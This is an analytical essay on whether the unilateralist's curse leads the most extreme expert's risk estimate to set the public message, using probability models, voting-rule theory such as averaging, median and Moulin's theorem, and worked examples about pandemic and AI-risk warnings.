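# The Unilateralist's Curse and Experts' Public Warnings: Does the Most Extreme Voice Set the Message?

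## The unilateralist's curse and the choice an expert faces

The unilateralist's curse is the tendency of a group of well-meaning people to act too often when each can act on his or her own fallible judgment without the others' agreement. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes it for acts such as publishing a dangerous discovery or cooling the planet with aerosols. It may also apply to the way experts warn the public. Suppose that twenty scientists study engineered pathogens. They all want fewer people to die in pandemics, and each privately puts the chance of a catastrophic release in the next ten years at about 5 percent. Each considers telling reporters that the chance is 30 percent, since a larger number might persuade the government to pay for better monitoring. Nineteen decide against it because they expect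 that someone will discover the exaggeration and the public will then trust the next warning less. The twentieth thinks the gain is worth that risk and gives the figure in a television interview. The next day, newspapers report that experts see a 30 percent chance of catastrophe, although none of the twenty believes it.

An expert's *credence* is the probability she privately assigns to an outcome, here 5 percent. The *public message* is the level of risk that an audience takes "the experts" to be reporting, here 30 percent. An expert *exaggerates* if she publicly states a risk higher than her credence because she thinks this will do good, and *softens* if she states a lower one for the same reason. A frightening number is not an exaggeration if the speaker believes it. Similarly, an expert whose own reading of the arguments gives 50 percent might lower her credence to 15 percent after learning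 that colleagues she respects put the figure far lower. If she then reports 15 percent, she is not softening, because that is now her credence.

An episode from the Covid-19 pandemic comes close to softening, though it concerned an estimated quantity and not the probability of a disaster. Anthony Fauci, who then directed the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, often had to say what share of the population needed immunity before the disease would fade away. According to a New York Times account reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, he tended at first to cite 60 to 70 percent, later "70, 75 percent", and by December 2020 figures of up to 85 percent. He told the newspaper that he had raised the number partly because of new science and partly on a gut feeling that the public was ready to hear it. According to The Washington Times (2020), he had hesitated to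 go as high as 90 percent some weeks earlier because many Americans still seemed sceptical of the vaccine. Fauci then rejected the charge that he had deliberately moved the goalposts. He said in KTVU's *Fauci claims herd immunity numbers were 'guestimates,' settles on 75-80%* that his earlier numbers had been guesses. If so, he had a wide range in mind and chose a point within it to suit the audience, which is milder than stating a number he thought false. Outsiders can rarely tell which of the two an expert has done, because they hear the number but don't know what the expert believes.

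### The curse and its reversal

A *unilateralist situation* is one in which any single member of a group can undertake or spoil an initiative, whatever the others think. In Bostrom and colleagues' first example, a team working on an HIV vaccine accidentally creates an airborne variant of the virus. Publishing the discovery could help some people build defences and others build a weapon. Most of the team think publication is too risky, but one member disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and the details soon spread.

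None of the scientists is selfish, and the one who publishes need not be a worse judge than the rest. Each scientist estimates how much good publication would do, and each estimate is somewhat off. If publication is a bad idea, most of them will see that. But the more people know the secret, the likelier it is that at least one of them overrates publication by enough to go ahead. Errors in the cautious direction do much less damage, because if one scientist wrongly holds back, some colleague will probably publish anyway. So the most optimistic estimate determines what happens. Auctions have the same structure. The bidder with the highest estimate of the item's value wins, and so tends to pay too much.

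The science writer Tom Chivers (2020) uses film spoilers as a more everyday example. A twist stays secret only if everyone who has seen the film cooperates, so one person can give it away, and that person may sincerely believe that doing so is harmless because the film is old.

The curse also applies to *spoiler cases*, in which any one member of a group can prevent something good. Bostrom and colleagues take their example from Norse mythology. The goddess of the underworld promises to release the god Baldr if all things weep for him, and all do except one giantess. Similarly, a single signatory can block a treaty that takes effect only when every signatory ratifies it. One expert can also undermine a warning. Suppose the public will take a pathogen seriously only if the whole field sounds worried. If nineteen experts state their concern but the twentieth, who fears panic, softens his view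 in a reassuring interview, the warning fails. Whether the boldest or the most reassuring expert has the advantage therefore depends on how much agreement an audience wants before it becomes alarmed.

Most audiences probably want to hear a warning from more than one expert, but not from all of them. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay about campaigns on behalf of AI systems that might have morally significant minds, describes a version of the curse in which no advocate can start a movement alone but any two can, so two mistaken optimists among many sensible people are enough to start one. Experts in a field are in the same position when a newspaper ignores one alarmed professor but runs the story once a second agrees.

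### Two ways of being extreme

The expert whose number ends up in the headline may be extreme in either of two ways. She may hold an unusually high credence and report it honestly, or she may hold an ordinary credence and be unusually confident that misstating it will help. The twentieth scientist in the opening example could have had the lowest credence in the group, say 3 percent, and still have announced 30 because he was more confident than the others that an overstatement would help.

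The curse in its original form concerns that second opinion. The initiative is the overstatement, its value is the good or harm it does, and the dangerous error is misjudging that value. The value is easy to misjudge because an expert has to guess how reporters will present the overstatement, whether officials will respond, and what will happen to the field's reputation if the truth comes out. Knowledge of viruses helps little with any of this. Even people who share an aim reach opposite conclusions about how prominently to discuss a danger. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper on how to mobilise the public about AI, argues that direct warnings of human extinction may not be the best strategy. Wilson, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that the conversation about AI's gravest risks is not gaining ground where it matters and calls for a deliberate effort to push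 it into the media.

An expert who honestly believes 30 percent and says so has made no misstatement, so she cannot have misjudged the effects of one. Her number distorts the public message only if the audience follows the most extreme estimate. If nineteen other experts say 5 percent, an audience that averages all twenty estimates arrives at 6.25 percent, while one that remembers only the highest arrives at 30. Bostrom and colleagues note that the average of many independent estimates tends to lie near the truth, while the highest tends to lie above it, and further above it in larger groups. So an audience that attends to the highest figure will overrate the danger even when every expert is candid.

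The exaggerator's influence also depends on the audience. If listeners averaged all twenty statements, he could claim that catastrophe was certain and the public message would still rise only to 9.75 percent. He would have some influence, but far less than the scientist with the airborne virus, who can decide for everyone. Colleagues can reasonably ask the exaggerator to state what he believes. But if they ask the honest outlier to bring her figure into line with theirs when she hasn't changed her mind, they are asking her to soften her warning to something she doesn't believe.

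### How well public warnings meet the conditions

The curse arises when members of a group share the same aims, each can act alone, each judges independently and may be wrong, and the act has the same effect whoever performs it. Public warnings meet some of these conditions better than others.

Experts on a danger mostly want less of it, so the condition of shared aims often roughly holds, but their careers are also at stake. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) briefly questions the common belief that experts overestimate risks out of caution. A cautious person can make an unbiased estimate and then choose the safe course, without inflating the number. The paper suggests that experts more likely inflate risks out of self-interest, since people punish them more harshly for failing to foresee a disaster than for raising undue alarm. The point about caution is weaker when one person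 estimates and another decides. A scientist who cannot order a monitoring programme herself may inflate her number to make an official cautious. Still, self-protection surely accounts for some overstatement, and it can distort advice in other ways too. In the model of *Why do experts give simple advice?* (2022), experts leave relevant conditions out of their advice to hide how confident they are and protect their reputations if the advice turns out wrong. When experts have such motives, the public may well hear the most extreme voice, but not because of the unilateralist's curse. Sharing evidence can help experts correct honest mistakes about what would do good, but it doesn't remove the reward for sounding alarmed.

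Any expert can give an interview alone, but it is less clear that one expert can fix the public message alone, because others can reply. When the grazier Thomas Austin released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859, nobody could take them back, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. The nineteen scientists, by contrast, can call a press conference. Bostrom and colleagues accept that the curse is milder for acts that others can undo, though they warn that people will waste effort undoing them and may end up repeatedly reversing each other's acts. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, goes further. He argues that society often turns individual error to good use through adversarial systems such as courts, markets and academia, and so contains the curse without requiring anyone to be perfectly rational. He makes exceptions for new technologies,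 poorly regulated areas and small probabilities of extreme harm. In the last of these, there is little data, so conclusions rest heavily on models and opinions vary widely. Experts give their gravest warnings about the subjects he excepts, so the reassuring part of his argument does not cover those warnings.

Replies also help only if somebody makes them. Before the 2009 earthquake in the Italian city of L'Aquila, the spokesperson for an official risk commission told the public that there was nothing to worry about. The commission's scientists could have corrected him at once, as *But since the affairs of men rest still uncertain* (2012) observes, but they did not, and his one reassuring statement became the public message. Whether it was softening in the sense used here depends on what the spokesperson believed.

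Experts' judgments are certainly fallible, but they are less clearly independent. People in one field read the same papers and attend the same conferences, and they may have entered the field for similar reasons. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) considers why specialists give higher probabilities of catastrophe than superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, even after the two groups have exchanged arguments. It leans towards the view that the specialists are too pessimistic. People who are gloomy about catastrophes are more likely to make a career of studying them, and their work may never correct that bias, whereas forecasters lose points for a general bias. This is a conjecture about selection, and the specialists might instead know more. But if it is right, a whole field may lean one way, and the average expert will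 then mislead the public along with the most extreme one. Experts also don't decide independently whether to exaggerate, because once the first has gone on television, the others know it and can answer him, copy him or keep quiet.

Pressure to conform complicates the choice further. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* lists forces that already hold people back from acting alone, including loyalty to friends and the punishment of dissenters. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, an essay by an advocate of stronger warnings, claims that many AI-safety organisations censor themselves, and reports that only one of 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations dialogue on AI mentioned "takeover". That count is weak evidence of self-censorship, since many of those who wrote in may have had other concerns. But if experts do generally hold back, the public message starts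 out too mild, and an expert who gives a more extreme warning may bring it nearer the truth. In their 2013 working paper *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas conceded that removing the curse while a bias towards conformity remains could make things worse. This is a problem for their principle of conformity, which proposes that people in unilateralist situations act alone less often.

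Public warnings fit worst with the condition that the effect should be the same whoever acts. Sulphate aerosols cool the planet whichever country releases them, but the effect of a warning depends on who gives it. When Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped to found modern AI, left Google and began to warn about the technology in 2023, his interviews drew so much attention that the rapper Snoop Dogg was soon citing him (Fortune, 2023). His estimate on BBC Radio 4 of a "10% to 20%" chance of an AI apocalypse became the subject of an article in ZME Science. A doctoral student with the same estimate would probably have reached few people. The curse worsens as more people gain the power to act alone, so if only five of a field's two thousand researchers can make news, the curse may be only as strong as it would be in a group of five. Those five may also differ from the rest of the field. *Digital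 minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* adds that error-prone and risk-loving people will act alone more often than others, and are likely to do so less competently.

For these reasons, the step from airborne viruses to public warnings is an analogy that needs testing, and no published experiment appears to have tested it directly. The closest is *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024), which reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges, and three supplementary studies with 847 more. Participants could impose a risky event on everyone, and they typically did so too often, although the fear of sole responsibility for a bad result sometimes restrained them. In that design one decision guarantees the event, and there is no audience that could doubt the speaker or listen to somebody else.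 *Spoiling the party* (Mol, Soraperra and van der Weele, 2024) includes both a speaker and a listener. In its online game, with 1,512 participants, a sender could pay a small cost to tell a receiver that a tempting and profitable choice would harm others, and senders spoke up more when the harm was large. But each receiver had only one sender, so no sender could be an outlier. A direct test would need several senders with the same aim, each free to misstate a risk, and an audience that has to combine what it hears into one number.

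## Theory: when the most extreme expert sets the message

### The chance that somebody exaggerates

Bostrom and colleagues give a formula for how often a group will act when it should not. Suppose that the initiative, an exaggerated warning, would on balance do harm, and let p be the probability that any one expert mistakenly expects it to do good. Each expert then refrains with probability 1 − p, and if the N experts in a field judge independently, they all refrain with probability (1 − p)^N. The probability P that at least one of them exaggerates is therefore

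P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

The size of p depends on how much harm the exaggeration would do and on how badly experts misjudge such things. In the model, each expert's estimate of the value of exaggerating is the true value plus a random error. The errors follow a bell curve centered on zero, and value is measured in units of their standard deviation, which is their typical size. If the true value of exaggerating is −1, an expert goes ahead only when she overrates it by more than 1. The chance of that, p, is 15.9 percent. P is then 49.9 percent for four experts, 57.8 percent for five and 96.8 percent for twenty. Strictly, P first passes 50 percent at five experts, not at four as Bostrom and colleagues write. If exaggerating were instead worth +1, four experts would all wrongly refrain in fewer than one in a thousand cases.

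These figures depend heavily on the ratio of harm to error. If the true value is −2, P for twenty experts drops to 36.9 percent, and at −3 it is below 3 percent. So even a large field will seldom produce a plainly disastrous exaggeration. The curse is strongest where the harm is modest and hard to foresee, as it probably is with most overstated risks.

Scientists may also dislike misstatement enough to underrate what it could achieve. In their 2013 working paper, Bostrom and colleagues point out that P still grows with the size of the group when estimates lean towards caution. P approaches certainty unless errors have an upper limit and the harm exceeds that limit. If the twenty experts each underrate exaggeration by one unit on average and its true value is −1, P is again 36.9 percent. Experts who know about the curse could lower P further by holding themselves to a stricter standard.

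A newspaper that waits for a second alarmed professor gives some protection, but mainly in small fields. With p at 15.9 percent, the chance that at least two experts exaggerate is 18 percent in a field of five experts and 85 percent in a field of twenty.

The same arithmetic applies to softening. If softening is as harmful as exaggerating and experts misjudge it as often, a field of twenty experts has a 96.8 percent chance of including at least one who softens. A large field will therefore probably produce both an overstatement and an understatement. What the public ends up believing depends on how large the misstatements are and how the audience responds to them.

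### How far the highest estimate lies from the rest

Even experts who report their credences honestly disagree, and the highest credence may lie far from the middle. This distance can be calculated in log-odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a probability of 10 percent corresponds to odds of 1 to 9. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio, here about −2.2. Log-odds suit small risks because they have no lower limit. An expert whose colleagues say 10 percent can be 30 percentage points above them but not 30 below, whereas in log-odds she can be equally far from them in either direction. Adding 1 to the log-odds of 10 percent gives 23 percent, and subtracting 1 gives 4 percent.

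Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 10 percent in a catastrophe, and experts' credences form a bell curve around it in log-odds, with a standard deviation of 1. About two-thirds of the experts then lie between 4 and 23 percent, which is a wide but not outlandish disagreement. The highest of twenty draws from a bell curve is, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the middle, which here means log-odds of about −0.33, or 42 percent. The lowest of the twenty is typically about 1.7 percent. In a field of a hundred, the highest is typically about 58 percent and the lowest about 0.9 percent. So if a field grows from twenty people to a hundred and the evidence stays the same, its most alarmed member goes from thinking the catastrophe probably won't happen to thinking it probably will.

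Whether this growth affects the public depends on the *aggregation rule*, the way an audience combines many experts' stated estimates into one public message. An audience that adopts the highest estimate believes 42 percent when there are twenty experts and 58 percent when there are a hundred. An audience that adopts the median (the middle estimate) or averages the log-odds believes about 10 percent in both cases. An audience that averages the percentages, as most people would, believes about 13 percent, because an expert at 42 percent raises the average far more than an expert at 1.7 percent lowers it. This error does not grow as more experts join.

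### Weight on the extreme

Few audiences ignore everyone except the most alarming expert. It is more realistic to suppose that they hear something of the general view and remember the highest figure too well. The *weight on the extreme*, w, is the share of the public message that comes from the highest (or lowest) statement and not from the average:

message = (1 − w) × average + w × highest

The average and the highest statement are both in log-odds. With w at 0.3 and twenty experts, the message is 0.3 × 1.87 = 0.56 above the average, which raises 10 percent to about 16 percent. The table gives the message for other weights and fields, again only as an illustration.

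| Number of experts | w = 0 | w = 0.3 | w = 0.5 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 14% | 17% | 26% |
| 20 | 10% | 16% | 22% | 42% |
| 100 | 10% | 19% | 28% | 58% |

So the most extreme voice can set the message to any degree, depending on the weight w. At w = 0.3, the twentieth expert has much more than a one-twentieth share of the influence, but the public's belief is still closer to the typical view than to hers. If the audience combines percentages instead of log-odds, the same weight produces a message of about 22 percent. Experiments are needed to measure how much weight real audiences give to extreme statements.

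Audiences also hear the lowest statement. If they give it the same weight as the highest, the two pulls cancel in log-odds and the message returns to 10 percent. Extreme experts on both sides therefore shift the message only if the audience favours one side. With a weight of 0.3 on the highest of twenty statements and 0.1 on the lowest, the message is about 14 percent. An audience that refuses to worry until nearly every expert does, as in a spoiler case, favours the reassuring side. A weight of 0.3 on the lowest statement alone lowers the message to about 6 percent.

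The two extremes cancel out only if the audience averages them in log-odds. Suppose a newspaper seeks balance by interviewing the most alarmed and the most sceptical of the twenty experts. A reader who simply averages their estimates of 42 percent and 1.7 percent gets about 22 percent, more than double the typical expert's estimate. For small risks, even coverage that gives both extremes equal space can therefore leave the public too worried.

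### Errors that experts share

All of this assumes that experts err independently, which is doubtful within a single field. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of 0.5, half of the variance comes from a source they all share, such as a flawed dataset, and only the other half makes their estimates differ. The highest of twenty credences is then typically about 29 percent rather than 42. If judgments about the value of exaggerating are equally correlated, the probability that somebody exaggerates falls from 96.8 to about 65 percent. In this respect, a field whose experts make similar errors is less subject to the curse.

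But if the common source pushes everyone upwards by one of its standard deviations, the median credence rises from 10 to 18 percent, and the highest of twenty rises to about 46. An audience that follows the median is then wrong by eight points, even though no extreme voice has misled it. Consulting more experts doesn't help much either when errors are correlated. The average of twenty credences has a typical error of 0.22 in log-odds if errors are independent, but 0.72 if their correlation is 0.5, and no number of additional experts can bring the latter below 0.71. Bostrom and colleagues mention Krishna Ladha's result that majority voting can tolerate a certain level of correlation without performing worse, but no way of combining the statements, including voting, can remove an error they all share.

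The average can also be too low. Piccione and Rubinstein observe in *Failing to correctly aggregate signals* that people fail to recognise that two weak signals of a rare event can together be strong evidence for it. Suppose that two experts both start from a credence of 1 percent, and each then finds an independent piece of evidence that raises it to 10 percent. Each piece has multiplied the odds by 11, so somebody who knew both would multiply the odds by 121 and arrive at 55 percent. Yet the average, median and maximum of the experts' credences are all 10 percent. The middle of expert opinion is a good target for the public message when experts disagree because they read the same evidence differently. When they hold different pieces of evidence, they need to pool them, and an alarming figure may be closer to the truth than it looks.

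### Why averaging invites exaggeration

The comparison so far seems to favour averaging because it dilutes the extreme expert's influence, but averaging also gives experts who know their statements will be diluted a reason to overstate them. The statistician Francis Galton complained in 1907 that averaging gives "voting power to cranks in proportion to their crankiness", and sensible experts can learn to gain influence in the same way, by exaggerating.

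Suppose that five experts have credences of 10, 15, 20, 30 and 50 percent, and that each wants the public to share their credence. The public averages their statements. If all five are honest, the message is 25 percent. The expert at 50 finds this too low and announces 100, which raises the message to 35. The three experts with the lowest credences now find it much too high, so they all announce 0, and the message falls to 26. The expert at 30 wants it slightly higher and announces 50. The statements are then 0, 0, 0, 50 and 100, and the message is 30 percent. No expert can now bring the message closer to their own credence by changing their statement, which makes this a Nash equilibrium.

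This example differs from the unilateralist's curse because nobody has misjudged anything. Each expert correctly sees that a misstatement will move the public towards what he or she believes. The misstatements partly offset each other, so the message is only five points above the honest average, even though four of the five statements are at 0 or 100. But the public loses information. Anyone who looked up the individual statements would conclude that three experts see no danger and one is certain of disaster.

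In *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule*, Renault and Trannoy (2005) prove that the average rule always leads to a single outcome, in which everyone who wants a higher result votes for the maximum and everyone who wants a lower one votes for zero. Only people who prefer exactly the final result may vote for anything in between. Renault and Trannoy study public spending rather than expert advice, but one of their real cases is a training tax that French firms must pay and may divide among schools as they like. *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation* (Renault and Trannoy, 2011) reports that firms, especially small ones, typically give the whole tax to one school.

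Renault and Trannoy also show that the outcome equals a median. For five experts with equal influence, it is the median of their five preferred messages and four fixed values, 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent. In the example, these nine numbers are 10, 15, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 and 80, so the outcome is 30 percent. Because the fixed values centre on 50 percent, strategic averaging tends to pull the message on a small risk upwards.

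The reason is that experts who think a small risk even smaller have little room to push the average down. If the honest average is 10 percent, a sceptic can announce a figure at most 10 points below it, while an alarmed expert can go up to 90 points above it. Renault and Trannoy calculate that in a large group with an honest average of μ, the strategic outcome lies between 1 − √(1 − μ) and √μ, which is about 5 to 32 percent when μ is 10 percent. In a very large field with the spread of credences in the earlier illustration, where the honest average was 13 percent, strategic averaging would give a message of about 20 percent, with a fifth of the experts announcing 100 and nearly all the others 0.

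Experts who announce certain doom or perfect safety do not stay credible for long, so the real effect should be smaller. Renault and Trannoy's model allows for this with a cap on votes, like the one Spain and Italy use when they let taxpayers direct part of their income tax to the church. If no expert could announce more than 60 percent and stay credible, the two most alarmed of the five would announce 60, the other three would announce 0, and the message would be 24 percent. People may also be less calculating than the theory assumes. Renault and Trannoy report that the first experiment on the average rule, by Marchese and Montefiori, found no strong misrepresentation, with results between the honest and the strategic outcome.

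The audience may also recognize the experts' strategy. Economists call statements *cheap talk* when speakers can make them without penalty and nobody can check them, and a sensible listener discounts them. A public that understood the five experts' motives would take the announcement of 100 percent to mean only "more than 30". But it could not then tell an expert who believes 50 percent from one who believes 95, and the second expert would have no way to give a stronger warning.

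### Rules that reward honesty

Now suppose the public adopts the median of the five statements. If all five are honest, the message is 20 percent. The expert at 50 would like it higher, but her statement is already above the median, so raising it to 100 changes nothing. The expert at 10 would like it lower, but he could move the median only by announcing more than 20, which would raise it. So no expert can do better than to be honest, whatever the others say. A rule with this property is called *strategyproof*.

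The survey *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) explains that the same argument works for a rule that adopts the lowest statement, the highest, or the one at any other fixed place in the order. An audience that always follows the most alarming expert therefore gives nobody a reason to overstate. The expert at 50 gets the message she wants by telling the truth and would overshoot if she said more. The others can't bring the message down. Everyone may as well be honest, but the public still ends up believing the most extreme credence in the field.

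*Peak-Robust Voting Rules* (2026) restates a theorem that Hervé Moulin proved in 1980. If a rule is strategyproof, treats n people alike, and never picks an outcome when everyone would prefer another, it must take the median of their n statements and n − 1 fixed values. This is the ordinary median when half of the fixed values are at the bottom of the scale and half at the top, and the highest statement when all of them are at the top. A plain average does not meet all three conditions.

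The following calculations illustrate five rules by applying each to the same five experts, whose credences are 10, 15, 20, 30 and 50 percent. They combine percentages rather than log-odds.

| How the audience combines the statements | Message if all are honest | Statements when each pursues his or her aim | Resulting message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 25% | 0, 0, 0, 50, 100 | 30% |
| Average without the highest and lowest | 22% | 0, 0, 0, 90, 100 | 30% |
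| 70% average, 30% highest | 32.5% | 0, 0, 0, 0, 100 | 44% |
| Median | 20% | 10, 15, 20, 30, 50 | 20% |
| Highest | 50% | 10, 15, 20, 30, 50 | 50% |

If audiences put some weight on the extreme, the mixed rule in the third row matters most for public warnings. Under it, the most alarmed expert gains more from each point of exaggeration than under a plain average, because her statement counts once in the average and again as the highest. Everyone else finds the message too high and lowers their statement to zero. A weight of only 0.3 on the highest statement is enough to bring the message to within six points of what she wants. She would do still better if the audience listened to her alone, but then she would have no need to exaggerate.

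*Trimming extreme opinions in preference aggregation* (Louis, Núñez and Xefteris, 2019) shows that discarding the highest and lowest statements before averaging, as figure skating does with judges' scores, doesn't remove the incentive to exaggerate. When the audience ignores the most extreme statement on each side, the expert at 30 percent is one of three who still count, and the other two announce zero. To get a message of 30 she must announce 90, where 50 was enough before. The incentive disappears only when the audience discards everything except the median.

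Louis and colleagues also tested this in a laboratory with groups of five. With more trimming, the group's decision moved towards the preferred value of its median member, as the theory predicts. People with extreme preferences became somewhat more honest, but under partial trimming they still misreported to a broadly similar extent. Behaviour became clearly more sincere only under the full median. Even then, people have to recognise that honesty is their best strategy, which isn't always easy. According to *Gibbard-Satterthwaite Success Stories and Obvious Strategyproofness* (2016), the median rule with three or more voters fails a stricter test, *obvious* strategyproofness, while the rules that adopt the lowest or the highest statement pass it.

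The median also gives strong protection against the unilateralist's curse. If each of twenty experts has a 15.9 percent chance of wrongly deciding to exaggerate, at least one almost certainly will. But the median will be exaggerated only if more than half of them exaggerate, and the chance of that is below one in ten thousand if they decide independently.

The median rule protects the message from a few exaggerators, but not from a whole field that has come to see exaggeration as useful. A strategyproof rule leads experts to state what they want the public to believe, which may differ from what they believe. Suppose all five experts think that officials discount every warning by half, and so want the public to believe twice their own credence. Under the median rule they would announce 20, 30, 40, 60 and 100 percent, and the message would be 40 percent, twice the median credence of 20 percent.

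Moulin's theorem also assumes that each expert likes a message less the further it moves from his or her ideal in either direction. *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules* (2026) cautions that real preferences need not satisfy such restrictions. The expert at 50 percent might think that moderate alarm is the worst outcome, because it leads to expensive half-measures, and so prefer a message of 15 to one of 20. She could bring the median down from 20 to 15 by announcing 5 percent, so the most worried member of the group would have a reason to understate her view.

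Somebody also has to apply the rule. An official panel can commit itself to publishing the median of its members' estimates, and *Level-Strategypoof Belief Aggregation and Application to Majority Judgment under Uncertainty* (Laraki and Varloot, 2021) develops methods for doing so. The methods are meant for cases such as volcanic eruptions and irreversible warming, where paying experts according to their accuracy is impossible because the event is too distant or a bad decision too harmful. They extend Moulin's result to experts who report a range of possible outcomes with a probability for each. For any threshold, such as a given eruption size, no expert can bring the panel's probability of crossing it closer to their own by misreporting. The general public has no such procedure for combining the statements that reach it, so an expert about to give an interview can only guess whether her figure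 will count as one among many or become the headline.

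## Theory: what restraint and coordination norms could achieve

Bostrom and colleagues propose the principle of conformity as a remedy for the curse. Under this principle, people who act for the common good in a unilateralist situation become less willing to act alone, by just enough that the group would act neither too often nor too rarely if everyone did the same. They can follow it by sharing information before they decide, by correcting their own estimates for the curse, or by deferring to the group's decision even if they still disagree with it.

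Suppose an expert's credence is 5 percent, but she plans to tell a reporter 30 percent because she thinks the overstatement will do good. To share information, she tells her colleagues beforehand what she plans to say and why, and listens to their objections. To correct her estimate, she asks how much good the overstatement would do if all her colleagues had considered it and decided against it. To defer, she makes it only if the group agrees, even if she remains convinced that it would help. The same rules apply to an expert who wants to soften a warning. In a spoiler case, where one reassuring voice can undo a warning, he asks how much good his reassurance would do if everyone else were willing to sound worried.

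### Talking to colleagues first

Talking to others helps most when the expert has missed something. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* gives an example with ten organisations, each of which misjudges a tricky initiative 10 percent of the time. The chance that none of them wrongly goes ahead is about 35 percent. If each checks its own reasoning and then asks outsiders to look for flaws, and this cuts the error rate to 3 percent, the chance rises to about 74 percent. The error rates are invented, but the example shows how much a group gains when each member becomes slightly more reliable. The essay also suggests that anyone with a promising idea should ask whether others have already had it and, if so, why none of them acted on it. An expert who notices that no colleague has ever announced 30 percent might learn something by asking why.

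Bostrom and colleagues note that talking may not resolve a unilateralist situation, because the people in it may not know who the others are, conversation takes time, and people often still disagree after hearing all the arguments. People who still disagree may be able to bargain. If one expert wants to overstate a risk and another wants to soften it, both may prefer candor from everyone to a public quarrel in which each misstates the risk.

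### Shading a warning like a bid

Ideally rational people would not need to bargain. Robert Aumann proved that if such people have the same prior beliefs and know each other's conclusions, they cannot go on disagreeing. Real experts start from different beliefs and often don't know what their colleagues have concluded. But an expert can still allow for her colleagues' judgment without hearing it, as careful bidders do at auctions.

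When twenty firms bid for an oil field, the winner tends to overpay. A careful firm therefore assumes that its own estimate is the highest of the twenty, works out what the field would be worth in that case, and bids no more than that. Economists call this *bid shading*. The expert can discount her estimate of an overstatement's value in the same way, because if she is the only one willing to make it, her estimate is probably the highest among her peers and probably too high.

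Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much caution this requires in a simple case. The true value of an initiative follows a bell curve centred on zero, and each person's estimate contains an error of the same typical size. If only one person can act, she should do so whenever her estimate is above zero. If two people can act, each should do so only when her estimate is above 0.54 times the typical error. With four people, the threshold rises to the typical error itself.

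The same calculation gives a threshold of about 1.8 for twenty experts. If all twenty keep to it, the chance that somebody makes an overstatement with a true value of −1 falls from 96.8 percent to about 5 percent. On these assumptions, the group loses almost nothing through restraint, because an overstatement with a true value of +1 would still go ahead about 99 percent of the time. Among twenty people, at least one nearly always overrates a good idea by enough to pass the higher threshold.

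The assumptions are demanding, however. Each expert has to know how many others could act, how large their errors are, and that the others are applying the same threshold. If one of the twenty ignores the threshold and acts on any estimate above zero, the chance of the harmful overstatement rises from 5 to about 20 percent, and if five ignore it, to about 59 percent. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually make such calculations, because the value of a real initiative is rarely given as a number.

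The right correction also depends on the audience, and the full correction is appropriate only when a single voice can set the message. In a true unilateralist situation, the expert's choice makes no difference if a colleague has already acted, so she supposes that all her colleagues have refused. But if the public averages what it hears, a second overstatement adds to the first. Her choice then matters whatever her colleagues do, and she has less reason to suppose that they have all refused.

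### What fifteen rational experts would do

The post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* examines how people would behave if they all reasoned this way. Its method comes from a 1998 paper by Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer on juries that must reach a unanimous verdict. In the post's model, an initiative is equally likely to help or to harm, and acting when it would harm is as bad as failing to act when it would help. Suppose the initiative is an overstated warning that any of fifteen experts could issue. They cannot confer, but each has a private impression of whether the warning would help, and that impression is right 75 percent of the time.

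If all fifteen experts follow their impressions, a harmful warning goes out unless every one of them judges it correctly. The chance that at least one gets it wrong is 1 − 0.75^15, or 98.7 percent. But a rational expert who expected the others to follow their impressions would stay silent even if her own was favourable. Her choice matters only if the other fourteen stay silent, which they would do only if all their impressions were unfavourable. Her favourable impression cancels one of these, leaving thirteen. Each multiplies the odds against the warning by three, so the chance that the warning would help is about one in 1.6 million.

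This answer is incomplete because the others can reason the same way. If they all stay silent whatever they think, she learns nothing about their impressions from their silence, so she should trust her own and speak. But the others should then do the same, which makes their silence informative again and restores her reason to stay silent.

The post resolves this with a strategy that involves chance. Experts with an unfavourable impression stay silent, and those with a favourable one speak with a probability x. The value of x has to make speaking and silence equally good for an expert with a favourable impression, since otherwise she would always choose the better of the two. With fifteen experts this requires

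0.75 × (1 − 0.75x)^14 = 0.25 × (1 − 0.25x)^14

The left side is the probability that she has a favourable impression and the other fourteen stay silent, given that the warning would help. The right side is the same probability given that the warning would harm. The solution is x = 0.145, so an expert who favours the warning should issue it about one time in seven. At least one expert then issues a harmful warning with probability 1 − (1 − 0.25x)^15, and no one issues a helpful one with probability (1 − 0.75x)^15. The table compares this strategy with three others under the same assumptions.

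| How the fifteen decide | Harmful warning goes out | Helpful warning does not go out | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each follows his or her own impression | 98.7% | almost never | 49.3% |
| Those in favour speak with probability 14.5% | 42.6% | 17.7% | 30.2% |
| One expert, chosen in advance, decides | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Majority vote | 1.7% | 1.7% | 1.7% |

Rational restraint more than halves the chance of a harmful warning and keeps it from approaching certainty as the field grows. In a very large field, that chance levels off at about 42 percent, and the chance of missing a helpful warning at about 19 percent. The post is right that the curse is not inevitable for well-meaning groups, and it cites studies of juries and auctions in which people partly behave as the theory predicts. But the rate of harmful warnings is still high. The experts could lower it by requiring more confidence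 before they speak, though they would then miss more helpful warnings. If a harmful warning is bad enough that they want to be 70 percent sure before speaking, it goes out in only 12 percent of cases, but they miss a helpful one in 67 percent.

These results are much worse than those for the threshold of 1.8, mainly because each expert here has only a yes-or-no judgment. The experts can't wait for an unusually strong reason to speak, so they can restrain themselves only by staying silent at random. Real experts have some idea of how strong their reasons are, though probably a less precise one than the threshold model assumes.

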